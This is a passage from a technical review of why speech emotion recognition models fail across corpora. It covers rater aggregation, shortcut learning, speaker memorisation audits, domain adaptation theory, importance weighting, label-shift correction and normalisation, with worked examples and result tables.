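Chou proposes an "all-inclusive rule" that keeps every clip and trains on the votes as a distribution, so a clip with three votes for anger and two for sadness counts as 60% angry and 40% sad. In tests on the four corpora in the table, models trained this way outperformed those trained under the majority or plurality rule.

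Giordano and colleagues also trained on vote shares, but UAR on the listeners' choices barely changed, at 0.736 against 0.731. Their result may differ from Chou's because they used the same clips in both conditions, while Chou's rule also adds clips that the other rules discard. The predicted probabilities did come much closer to the listeners' actual votes, with divergence falling from 1.22 to 0.51 (0 is a perfect match). This would help a system that has to recognise when people are likely to disagree.

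### Matching the raters of two corpora

Raters also differ between corpora. IEMOCAP had six and MSP-IMPROV had 1,496. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, tried to account for this by predicting individual people's ratings. They trained a network on MSP-Podcast with a separate output for each of 1,998 raters. For each rater in a target corpus, they found the MSP-Podcast rater whose output best matched that person's ratings on a set of sample clips. They then used the matched outputs on new clips, without retraining the network, and averaged them to predict the average rating.

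These are the concordance correlation coefficients (CCC) for the average rating:

| Method | Arousal, IEMOCAP | Arousal, MSP-IMPROV | Arousal, MuSE | Valence, IEMOCAP | Valence, MSP-IMPROV | Valence, MuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on average ratings | 0.629 | 0.479 | 0.619 | 0.505 | 0.466 | 0.544 |
| All 1,998 raters averaged | 0.601 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.504 | 0.517 | 0.611 |
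| Matched raters | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.719 | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.625 |
| First network, retrained on the target | 0.695 | 0.586 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.597 | 0.655 |

Matching helped on MSP-IMPROV and MuSE, and for arousal it beat retraining on the target's average ratings. It made almost no difference on IEMOCAP, where only four raters had labelled enough clips to be included. For valence, most of the gain came from averaging all 1,998 raters rather than from matching, and averaging requires no target ratings. Matching does require target ratings, but 15 to 20 per rater were usually enough.

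It is less clear that the matched raters hear emotion in the same way. Tavernor and Mower Provost matched them by CCC, which is also higher when two sets of ratings have similar means and spreads. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pairing people who use the rating scale similarly, such as those who avoid its extremes.

### Do appraisal ratings transfer better than emotion categories?

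Another approach is to ask raters how a person evaluates an event, such as whether they expected it and can cope with it, instead of asking for an emotion category. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from these evaluations. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ratings of them transfer better between age groups than emotion categories do.

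Researchers recorded 52 young adults doing computerised memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant, and compared them with an earlier corpus of older adults. Both corpora used the same procedure, which removes many of the usual differences between corpora. Raters judged the intensity of emotions such as "frustrated" and "relaxed", as well as five dimensions: novelty, pleasantness, whether events helped the person's goals, ability to cope, and arousal. The models used voice, words and video. When trained and tested on the young adults, they reached an average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.25 for the five emotions selected for the comparison and 0.37 for the five dimensions.

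In the test across age groups, Fournier and colleagues treated correlations within 0.1 of zero as no better than chance. They weighed the evidence using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For emotion categories, the evidence favoured chance-level performance on young adults by a factor of 19 and was inconclusive on older adults. For appraisal dimensions rated once per clip, the evidence favoured above-chance performance by factors of 57 on young adults and 14 on older adults.

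Models that predict appraisal dimensions still performed above chance on the other age group, and Fournier and colleagues conclude that these dimensions generalise better. However, appraisal dimensions were easier to predict to begin with, and the same analysis found very strong evidence, by a factor of more than 1,000, that the loss from changing age group did not depend on the type of rating. The experiment gives a reason to collect appraisal ratings, but little reason to think that their relation to voice, words and face changes less with age.

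## Why does a model learn cues that hold in only one corpus?

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on the source corpus. Cues from the voice and the room can both reduce these errors, and the source corpus alone doesn't show which will work on other corpora. If a cue from the room predicts the label better than cues from the voice, the model with the lowest training error will rely on the room cue.

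### An example with two cues

Suppose half the clips in a corpus are angry and half are calm, and a model can detect two cues. A vocal cue, such as raised pitch, indicates the right emotion in 80% of clips in any corpus. A recording cue, such as an electrical hum, does so in 95% of clips in the training corpus but only 50% elsewhere. Within each emotion, the two cues are independent.

If the pitch suggests anger and the hum suggests calm, Bayes' rule gives the probability in the training corpus that the clip is calm:

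$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.23} \approx 0.83$$

The rule that scores best on the training corpus therefore follows the recording cue whenever the two cues disagree, so the vocal cue never changes the answer. This rule scores 95% in the training corpus and 50%, or chance, elsewhere. A rule that used only the vocal cue would score 80% in both, but a developer who compared held-out scores from the training corpus would reject it for being 15 points worse.

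The model's confidence doesn't reveal the failure either. In the new corpus, the two cues still disagree on half the clips. On these clips, the model assigns its answers an 83% probability of being correct, but only 20% are.

Real speech has more than one vocal cue. With three independent vocal cues, each right 80% of the time, the rule that scores best in training overrides the recording cue only when all three vocal cues contradict it. This rule is right 97% of the time in training and 75% elsewhere, while a majority vote of the vocal cues would be right 90% of the time in both. A shortcut can therefore cause a large but partial loss of accuracy, like many of the losses in cross-corpus tests. With several training corpora, researchers can use methods such as invariant risk minimisation to look for cues whose relation to the label stays the same across them.

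### Recording cues in real audio

Researchers can test whether a model learns shortcuts by adding them to its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on five kinds of sound, each paired with an unrelated background, such as birds with wind or cars with male speech. For four of the five pairs, the classifiers recognised the target sound more often when the background was present. There was no such effect for dogs paired with a clock, so a model does not learn every available shortcut.

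Clinical speech corpora may already contain shortcuts. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on only the silent parts of recordings from five such corpora, with different speakers in the training and test sets. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, classifiers using features from the pretrained network wav2vec 2.0 had an F1 score of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. This suggests that the recordings of patients and healthy speakers differ in background noise or equipment. But the dysarthria corpus has only 15 speakers, so the test set contained about three.

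Their other results are mixed. For depression, silence and full recordings both scored 0.74, but always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so neither result shows much. In the two Parkinson's corpora, silence did worse than full recordings with these features, scoring 0.46 against 0.74 in one corpus and 0.65 against 0.75 in the other.

Recording cues probably help a model less in acted emotion corpora, because each actor usually performs every emotion in the same room. The model is more likely to use wording as a shortcut, as in SAVEE and eNTERFACE.

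### Why easy cues have an advantage

In the two-cue example, the model relies on the recording cue because it predicts better in training. Neural networks also tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to classify pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, size and location each identified the object, but the network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects' positions changed.

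In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easy it is to extract. They generated data with two features, one that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but had a larger amplitude in the input. When the difference in amplitude was large enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models.

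They found the same with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. An image network relied more on the object that covered four times as many pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Similarly, a network might rely more on a hum that runs through a whole recording than on a brief tremor in the voice, even when the tremor predicts the label better in the training corpus.

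Later work has qualified some of the best-known evidence for this preference:

- **Simple features:** An experiment from 2020 joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half identified the class. Every network relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that use the photograph too.
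- **Texture:** Geirhos and colleagues cited evidence that image networks recognise objects by texture and largely ignore shape. That evidence came from images whose texture and shape belonged to different objects. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.
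- **More data:** Geirhos and colleagues argued that shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks can switch to more complex features when they have enough data, and confirmed this on a partly artificial benchmark.

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, in which the preferred rule is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe and to correct for its errors on the training labels. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex vocal rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Corrections take about 0.29 bits per clip for the shortcut and 0.08 for the vocal rule, so the vocal rule needs fewer bits in total above roughly 4,400 clips. If the vocal rule were right only 80% of the time, its corrections would take 0.72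 bits per clip and it would always need more bits than the shortcut. More data from one corpus can therefore replace a shortcut with a more general rule only if that rule also predicts better in that corpus.

### Why models with equal test scores can differ elsewhere

Suppose the vocal and recording cues are each right in 95% of training clips. A model that follows either one will score 95% on held-out clips from the same corpus. If the vocal cue is just as reliable in a new corpus but the recording cue drops to 50%, the model that follows the vocal cue will still score 95% there, and the other will score 50%.

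D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They distinguish this from structural failure, where the best rule for the training data is wrong for the target, as in the original two-cue example. A structural failure should affect every well-trained model in much the same way, while underspecification makes the models differ.

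In one test, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines choices such as the initial parameters. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

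The 56-point fall in the average is much larger than the variation between seeds. Underspecification explains why some of these classifiers handle pixelated images better than others, but not why all of them do badly.

The variation can be large in speech recognition too. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech recogniser to 460 hours of audiobooks with six different random seeds. Across seeds, the share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different corpus. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice.

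Ginjala and colleagues also measured how much the random seed changed the difference in error rates between ethnic groups. This variation grew when they increased the training speech from 100 to 460 hours of similar audiobooks. It shrank, but did not disappear, when they added 500 hours of more varied audiobooks. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, although their direct test of this was inconclusive. A difference of a few points between two methods on a new corpus is weak evidence that one is better if each was trained only once.

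### An audit of speaker memorisation

A model may also depend on having heard the test speakers during training. Prince Baah-Mensah and Dennis Asamoah Owusu audited this effect in *Beyond Accuracy*, published in October 2026. They took seven model configurations from five published papers and tested each on RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, giving 21 model-dataset pairs. They first split the clips at random, so the same speakers appeared in training and test, and then repeated the test with held-out speakers.

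Four configurations used augmentation, which adds altered copies of the clips to the data, for instance with a different pitch or speed. These are the accuracies in per cent, with shared speakers before the arrow and held-out speakers after it:

| Model | Augmented copies | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
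| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Transformer on images of the sound spectrum | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer (convolutional network and transformer) | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Same network with LSTM layers | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
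| Same network with GRU layers | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

Accuracy fell in all 21 pairs, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. EmoFormer's accuracy also fell from 80.4% to 49.6% on EARS, a corpus with 107 speakers. Chance accuracy is between 12.5% and 14.3% throughout.

Frozen wav2vec 2.0, whose parameters stay fixed while a small classifier learns from its output, had the best held-out accuracy on every corpus. Its drops in accuracy, of 7 to 26 points, were also among the smallest. The transformer's drops were about as small, but it was much less accurate to begin with.

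Pretraining is unlikely to have removed information about the speaker from the wav2vec 2.0 features, although Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest it may have. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used frozen wav2vec 2.0 features to identify which of 38 people was speaking, with about 96% accuracy. A better explanation may be that these features already represent emotion well, so the classifier can learn from fewer speakers.

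### Is speaker memorisation the cause?

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published accuracy on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. Their results don't establish this. In RAVDESS, every actor recorded the same mix of emotions, so knowing who is speaking gives no information about the emotion.

In medical data, unlike in an emotion corpus, each person usually has a single label, their diagnosis. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes a classifier that learned only to recognise people from their brain activity. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it named separated the depressed people from the healthy ones perfectly. In an emotion corpus, familiarity with a speaker can help only in combination with other cues. For example, a model that has learned how loudly someone normally talks might recognise when that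 person is shouting. This would help it recognise emotion, but would work poorly for speakers who weren't in the training data.

Augmentation may explain much of the drop. In the test with shared speakers, the audit followed the original papers and made the altered copies before splitting the data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that the test set can then consist mostly of variants of training examples. If each clip had three altered copies and 80% of all versions went into training, more than 99% of test items would have another version of the same recording in the training data, and a model could score well by recognising the recording.

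The losses fit this explanation. Configurations with augmentation lost 46 points on average, and those without lost 18. On each corpus, every augmented configuration lost more than every unaugmented one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the four augmented configurations come from only two papers and differ from the others in design.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu state that augmentation was identical in both conditions, but they also write that, with held-out speakers, they augmented only the training clips and tested on clean recordings. If the second statement is correct, the two conditions differ in more than their speakers.

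The result on EARS also points to copies. The audit used 749 clips from 107 speakers with seven emotions, which equals one clip per speaker and emotion. If the clips were chosen that way, a test speaker's other recordings all had different labels, so recognising the voice alone would suggest a wrong emotion. Yet EmoFormer, which used augmentation, scored 31 points higher when the training and test sets shared speakers.

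Near-copies might explain some of the drops in the unaugmented configurations, although copies can't. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, each actor performed every utterance twice. A random split will often put one take in training and the other in the test set. This may be why all seven configurations lost more on RAVDESS than on EMO-DB, even though RAVDESS has more speakers.

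A shortage of training speakers probably matters most on SAVEE, where all seven configurations had their largest losses. One of the four speakers is held out for testing and another for validation, which leaves only two for training, although the audit's text gives the number as three. A model trained on two men may fail on a third because the training data has too little variety, even if the model memorised nobody. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) raises the same alternative for medical data, where removing a person can also remove a pattern that the model needed to learn.

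*Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition* (Atmaja and Sasou, 2022) gives some idea of how much speakers matter when there are many of them. The study used a larger Japanese corpus, with 100 speakers reading 200 sentences, no augmentation and the same amount of training data in each condition. With four emotions, chance accuracy is 25%.

| Test clips | Accuracy |
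|---|---|
| Random selection | 89.4% |
| New speakers, familiar sentences | 86.6% |
| Familiar speakers, new sentences | 62.4% |
| New speakers, new sentences | 70.7% |

Accuracy fell by 3 points on new speakers and by 27 on new sentences. As in eNTERFACE, each sentence belongs to one emotion, so a model can identify the emotion from the wording. The exact figures are uncertain because the test-set sizes imply that the new-speaker test had only two speakers and the new-sentence test only four sentences. These small samples may be why accuracy was higher when both speakers and sentences were new than when only the sentences were. But neither comparison is evidence that familiar voices account for most of the accuracy.

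### An experiment that would separate the causes

Yeh and colleagues isolated the effect of testing a model on speakers it heard in training, using interviews with depressed and healthy people. They kept the test clips and the number of training clips fixed and varied only whether some training clips came from the test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model scored 97.65% with those speakers in the training set and 58.74% without them. The effect should be smaller for emotion, because a speaker's identity does not determine the label.

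The same design would work for emotion, with a corpus in which many people say each of many sentences in every emotion. The baseline training set would contain neither the speakers nor the sentences of the test clips. Each comparison would then replace the same number of training clips with one kind of related material:

| Replacement clips | What a gain over the baseline would measure |
|---|---|
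| Test speakers saying other sentences | Familiarity with the voice |
| Other speakers saying the test sentences | Familiarity with the wording |
| Second takes of the test clips | Near-copies, as in RAVDESS |
| Altered copies of the test clips | Augmentation before splitting |

Researchers could measure the effect of having few speakers by training the baseline on two, four, eight and more people, keeping the total number of clips the same. They would need to repeat each condition with several seeds. If Baah-Mensah and Owusu are right, most of the gain should already appear with the test speakers' other sentences. The results on EARS and the Japanese corpus suggest instead that the gain will be small with those sentences and much larger with altered copies.

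## When can a model transfer, and can reweighting or normalising the data achieve it?

A model's error on a new (target) dataset has an upper limit that depends on its error on the training (source) dataset, how much the two datasets' inputs differ, and how well the best single rule could do on both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved this for tasks with two classes in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Developers can estimate the first two from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but estimating the third requires target labels.

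### The bound and its three terms

Let H be the set of rules that a training method can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of measurements. If error means the share of wrong answers, then for every rule f in H

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_S, P_T) + \lambda$$

The first term, R_S(f), is the source error, which the ordinary held-out test estimates.

The second term measures how much the inputs differ, as far as rules in H can detect. Take two rules g and g′ from H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The term is the largest such difference over all pairs:

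$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_S, P_T) = \max_{g,\,g' \in H} \big|\,P_S(g \neq g') - P_T(g \neq g')\,\big|$$

The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both datasets.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule with the lowest joint error. f can be wrong on the target only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. They disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_S(f) + R_S(g) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound, since R_S(g) + R_T(g) is λ. The same steps work with more than two classes.

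To estimate the second term, developers can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much like "Name That Dataset". If its average error rate on the two datasets is e, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e. A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, so the estimate is zero. One that is right 60% of the time gives 0.2, and one that is right 97.5% of the time gives 0.95. An estimate of 0.95 makes the bound useless, because it limits the target error to 95% plus the other two terms. Classifiers can often tell speech corpora apart with about that accuracy.

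The estimate also tends to be too low, because training may not find the best classifier and because the bound depends on disagreements between pairs of rules, which can separate the datasets better than a single rule can. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error. For a linear classifier with 1,600 measurements, that term alone exceeds 1 unless there are more than 700,000 unlabelled examples from each dataset.

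The estimate can still help developers choose a source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance was too large for the bound to give a useful limit on the error. But classifiers trained on sources further from clothing reviews by this estimate had higher error.

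### Why the third term needs target labels

Calculating λ requires target labels, because it depends on how often a rule is wrong on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to calculate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. They ignored λ for the Amazon reviews because the same rule, counting words of praise as positive and words of complaint as negative, should work for every product.

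Emotion corpora justify less confidence. If the source and target were the same Italian recordings, one labelled with the intended emotions and the other with the emotions listeners chose, the second term would be zero. But λ would be at least 0.209, because the two labels differ on that share of the clips.

The choice of H affects both terms. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, note that if H contains only the rules "always yes" and "always no", it cannot distinguish the inputs of any two datasets. Such an H is useless for recognising emotion, so λ is large. Domain-adversarial training changes the features to reduce the second term, but this can increase λ.

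### What no algorithm can guarantee

Covariate shift might seem to make λ harmless, because the relation between input and label stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that it does not. Their results apply to every algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

- Covariate shift and a small difference in inputs do not guarantee success if λ may be large.
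- Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee success if the inputs may differ greatly.

For any such algorithm and any amount of data, there is a task that meets the stated conditions but on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of a target error of 50% or more.

The proofs use pairs of tasks that look the same to the algorithm, as with the two sets of labels for the Italian corpus. Suppose the only input is loudness, and every available rule labels clips angry if they are louder than some cutoff. The source clips are all calm and have odd numbers of decibels, while the target clips have even numbers over the same range. With enough different levels, every range of loudness contains almost the same share of both corpora, so the second term is close to zero. The target clips might be all calm or all angry. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no loudness occurs in both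 corpora and so their labels cannot conflict. The algorithm's answer for each target clip is right in only one of the two cases, so its error rate is 50% or more in at least one of them.

Real corpora don't divide into odd and even decibels, but two of them rarely contain exactly the same input. Assuming covariate shift therefore rules out very little unless one also assumes that similar inputs have similar labels. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) describes covariate shift as often meaningless in practice.

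These worst-case theorems show that an algorithm cannot guarantee success under such conditions, not that it will usually fail. When λ and the difference in inputs are both small, the bound guarantees that a model with low source error also has low target error, without assuming covariate shift.

Unlabelled target data can also help in some settings. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe cases where most of the examples needed can be unlabelled ones from the target. But they also show that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

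### Weighting the source to resemble the target

Sometimes the source contains the same kinds of recording as the target, but in different proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each source example more or less heavily, according to how much more common its input is in the target:

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\,\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

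The equation holds under covariate shift if every input in the target can also occur in the source. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) credit the method to Shimodaira (2000).

Suppose 80% of the training recordings come from a studio and 20% from telephone calls, while the target data has the opposite proportions. A model is wrong on 5% of studio recordings and 25% of telephone recordings.

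| | Studio | Telephone | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% |
| Share of target | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21% |
| Weight | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | |

The error rises from 9% to 21%, although the model does no worse on either kind of recording. A developer can correctly estimate the 21% error without target labels by applying the weights to held-out source clips.

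The estimate is less precise, because it depends mostly on the telephone clips. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted recordings that would be about as informative. For 1,000 source recordings, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250} \approx 308$$

If only 1% of the source were telephone speech, each telephone clip would need a weight of 80, and the 1,000 recordings would be about as informative as 16 unweighted ones. With no telephone speech at all, the method fails because there are no telephone clips to weight. The estimated error would be the 5% measured on studio clips, however badly the model did on telephone speech.

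Weighting the test examples only corrects the estimate of a model's error. To lower the error itself, developers also weight the training examples so that mistakes on telephone clips count more. This helps most when the model must give up accuracy on one kind of recording to gain it on the other. It may do little for a large network that already classifies every training clip correctly, because its training error is zero whatever the weights.

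In practice the weights are unknown. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, using equal numbers of clips from each. If it gives a clip a probability p of coming from the target, the clip's weight is p / (1 − p). But if the classifier's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, almost every source clip gets a weight close to zero, and the few that it mistakes for target clips dominate the training.

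### When weighting helps and when it harms

Even with exact weights, the result depends on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm. An example adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues again uses loudness, now on a scale from 0 to 100. The source clips are spread evenly over the scale. Clips from 85 to 95 are angry, and all others are calm. The model must label every clip above a single cutoff as angry and the rest as calm. The best cutoff is 85, which gives a source error of 5%.

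Suppose the target contains only clips above 95. Weighting then uses only the source clips above 95, which are calm, so the model learns to call every target clip calm. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the target clips are calm, but increases it from zero to 100% if they are angry. The training data are identical in both cases, and in both some cutoff has a joint error of 10% or less. The angry case violates the covariate shift assumption, but a developer could not discover this without target labels.

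Results for emotion recognition are much less extreme. Hassan, Damper and Niranjin (2012), in *On Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, tested three ways of estimating the weights on acted corpora in Danish, German (EMO-DB) and Serbian. They trained a classifier on two corpora and tested it on the third, using the four emotions all three share. The table gives unweighted average recall (UAR) in per cent, where chance is 25%. The last row comes from classifiers trained on other speakers from the test corpus.

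| Method | Danish | German | Serbian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 40.5 | 39.5 | 63.3 | 47.8 |
| Weakest weighting method on average (KLIEP) | 43.3 | 41.3 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Best weighting method on average (uLSIF) | 44.7 | 46.1 | 64.5 | 51.8 |
| Trained on the test corpus, no weighting | 76.0 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 80.7 |

All three methods helped on every corpus, but the best one recovered only 4 of the 33 points lost by changing corpus. It did better at separating high from low arousal, where average UAR rose from 75.7% to 82.0%.

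Hassan and colleagues attribute the loss to covariate shift because the measurements differ between training and test data. When they held out speakers within a corpus, between 35% and 77% of the 6,552 measurements had significantly different distributions in the two sets, compared with 5% to 7% when the same speakers appeared in both. This shows that P(x) changes, but it doesn't show that P(y | x) stays the same, as covariate shift requires. The gains from weighting may be small because the labels follow different rules or because two corpora contain too few clips resembling those in the third, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

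### Correcting for different class proportions

If two corpora differ only by label shift, developers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. They multiply each class's probability by that class's share of the target data, divide by its share of the source data, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model trained on a corpus in which half the clips are angry gives a new clip a 60% probability of anger. If only 5% of clips in the target are angry, the corrected probability is

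$$\frac{0.6 \times \frac{0.05}{0.5}}{0.6 \times \frac{0.05}{0.5} + 0.4 \times \frac{0.95}{0.5}} = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.76} \approx 0.07$$

Anger has gone from the more likely answer to a very unlikely one. The original model would have to assign anger a probability above 95% for "angry" to be the better answer on the target dataset.

This correction raises accuracy but can lower UAR. UAR weights every class equally, so the decision rule that maximises it does not depend on the class proportions. A model trained on balanced classes already has the right cutoff for UAR, and the correction would make it miss most of the angry clips.

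Label shift alone also cannot explain a drop in UAR. If angry clips sound the same in both corpora, a model recognises the same share of them in both, however common they are. When a model's UAR falls from source to target by more than chance variation, the inputs within each class or the labelling must have changed as well.

### Estimating class proportions without target labels

The correction requires the class proportions of the target, which developers may not know. Zachary Lipton and colleagues showed in 2018 how to estimate them from a classifier's mistakes on the source. Suppose that on held-out source clips, a classifier calls 80% of angry clips and 10% of calm clips angry. If the share of angry clips in the target is q, and the clips within each class have not changed, the share of target clips that it calls angry will be

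$$0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1 - q)$$

If the classifier calls 13.5% of the target clips angry, solving for q gives 5%. With more classes, each class has its own equation, and the method solves them together.

The estimate is wrong if the inputs within a class change. Suppose 5% of target clips are angry, but a different microphone makes the classifier label 20% of calm clips as angry instead of 10%. It then labels 23% of all target clips as angry, and the estimated share of angry clips is about 19%. Correcting the model with this figure would be better than assuming that half the clips are angry, but still far from right. The method also cannot represent an emotion missing from the source.

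A weak classifier causes a different problem, because it magnifies small errors. If it labels 30% of angry clips and 25% of calm clips as angry, solving for q means dividing by the difference, 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the share of clips labelled angry then changes the estimate by 20 points.

### Normalising each corpus separately

Normalisation changes the measurements rather than the weights. The usual version, z-normalisation, rescales each measurement to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within its corpus, which removes a constant difference in loudness between corpora.

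In *Unsupervised Learning in Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2011), Zhang, Weninger and colleagues compared several kinds of normalisation on six corpora, training on five and testing on the sixth. Arousal and valence each had two classes, so chance unweighted average recall (UAR) is 50%.

| Normalisation | Arousal, each corpus separately | Arousal, after pooling | Valence, each corpus separately | Valence, after pooling |
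|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 63.7 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Rescale to the range −1 to 1 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| z-normalisation | 66.6 | 65.3 | 57.2 | 57.4 |

Z-normalising each corpus separately gained 1.3 points for arousal and nothing for valence. The kind of normalisation mattered more. Rescaling by range did worst in every column, probably because the two most extreme clips determine the scale, so one shout can compress the values of all the other clips. The experiment did not include unnormalised data, so it does not show how much normalisation gains in total.

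Normalising each corpus separately can also cause errors when class proportions differ. Suppose angry clips average 70 decibels and calm ones 60 in both corpora, but half the source clips and only 5% of the target clips are angry. The source mean is then 65 and the target mean 60.5. After subtracting the means, a cutoff of zero is halfway between the two emotions' averages in the source, but only half a decibel above the average calm clip in the target. If the loudness of calm clips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 decibels in both corpora, the share of them wrongly called angry rises from 11% in the source to 45% in the target. Without normalisation, it would have stayed at 11%.

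Some researchers avoid this by calculating the mean and standard deviation only from clips that seem neutral, which requires a way to find such clips. Others normalise each speaker separately, to remove differences between naturally loud and quiet people. Kaya and Karpov, in *Efficient and effective strategies for cross-corpus acoustic emotion recognition*, combine this with rescaling individual values and each clip's measurements as a whole. But if a caller is angry throughout a recording, normalising by speaker also removes much of the evidence of anger, because it subtracts that caller's average.

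### Adapting a network while it is in use

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. The layers use values stored during training, which may not fit a new dataset. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces these with values from the current batch of unlabelled test examples, which normalises the new dataset inside the network.

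*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested this on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Replacing the stored values raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average. The gain was 3.5 points at the lowest severity (86.9% to 90.4%) and 23.1 points at the highest (56.5% to 79.6%).

Each of the three adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation on 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original network was already right at least 90% of the time. The methods probably did worse because they replaced stored values that still fitted well, estimated from the whole training set, with noisier estimates from 200 images. The test images contain equal numbers of each class, so the study does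 not cover cases where normalisation corrects for a change in class proportions as if it were a change in recording conditions.

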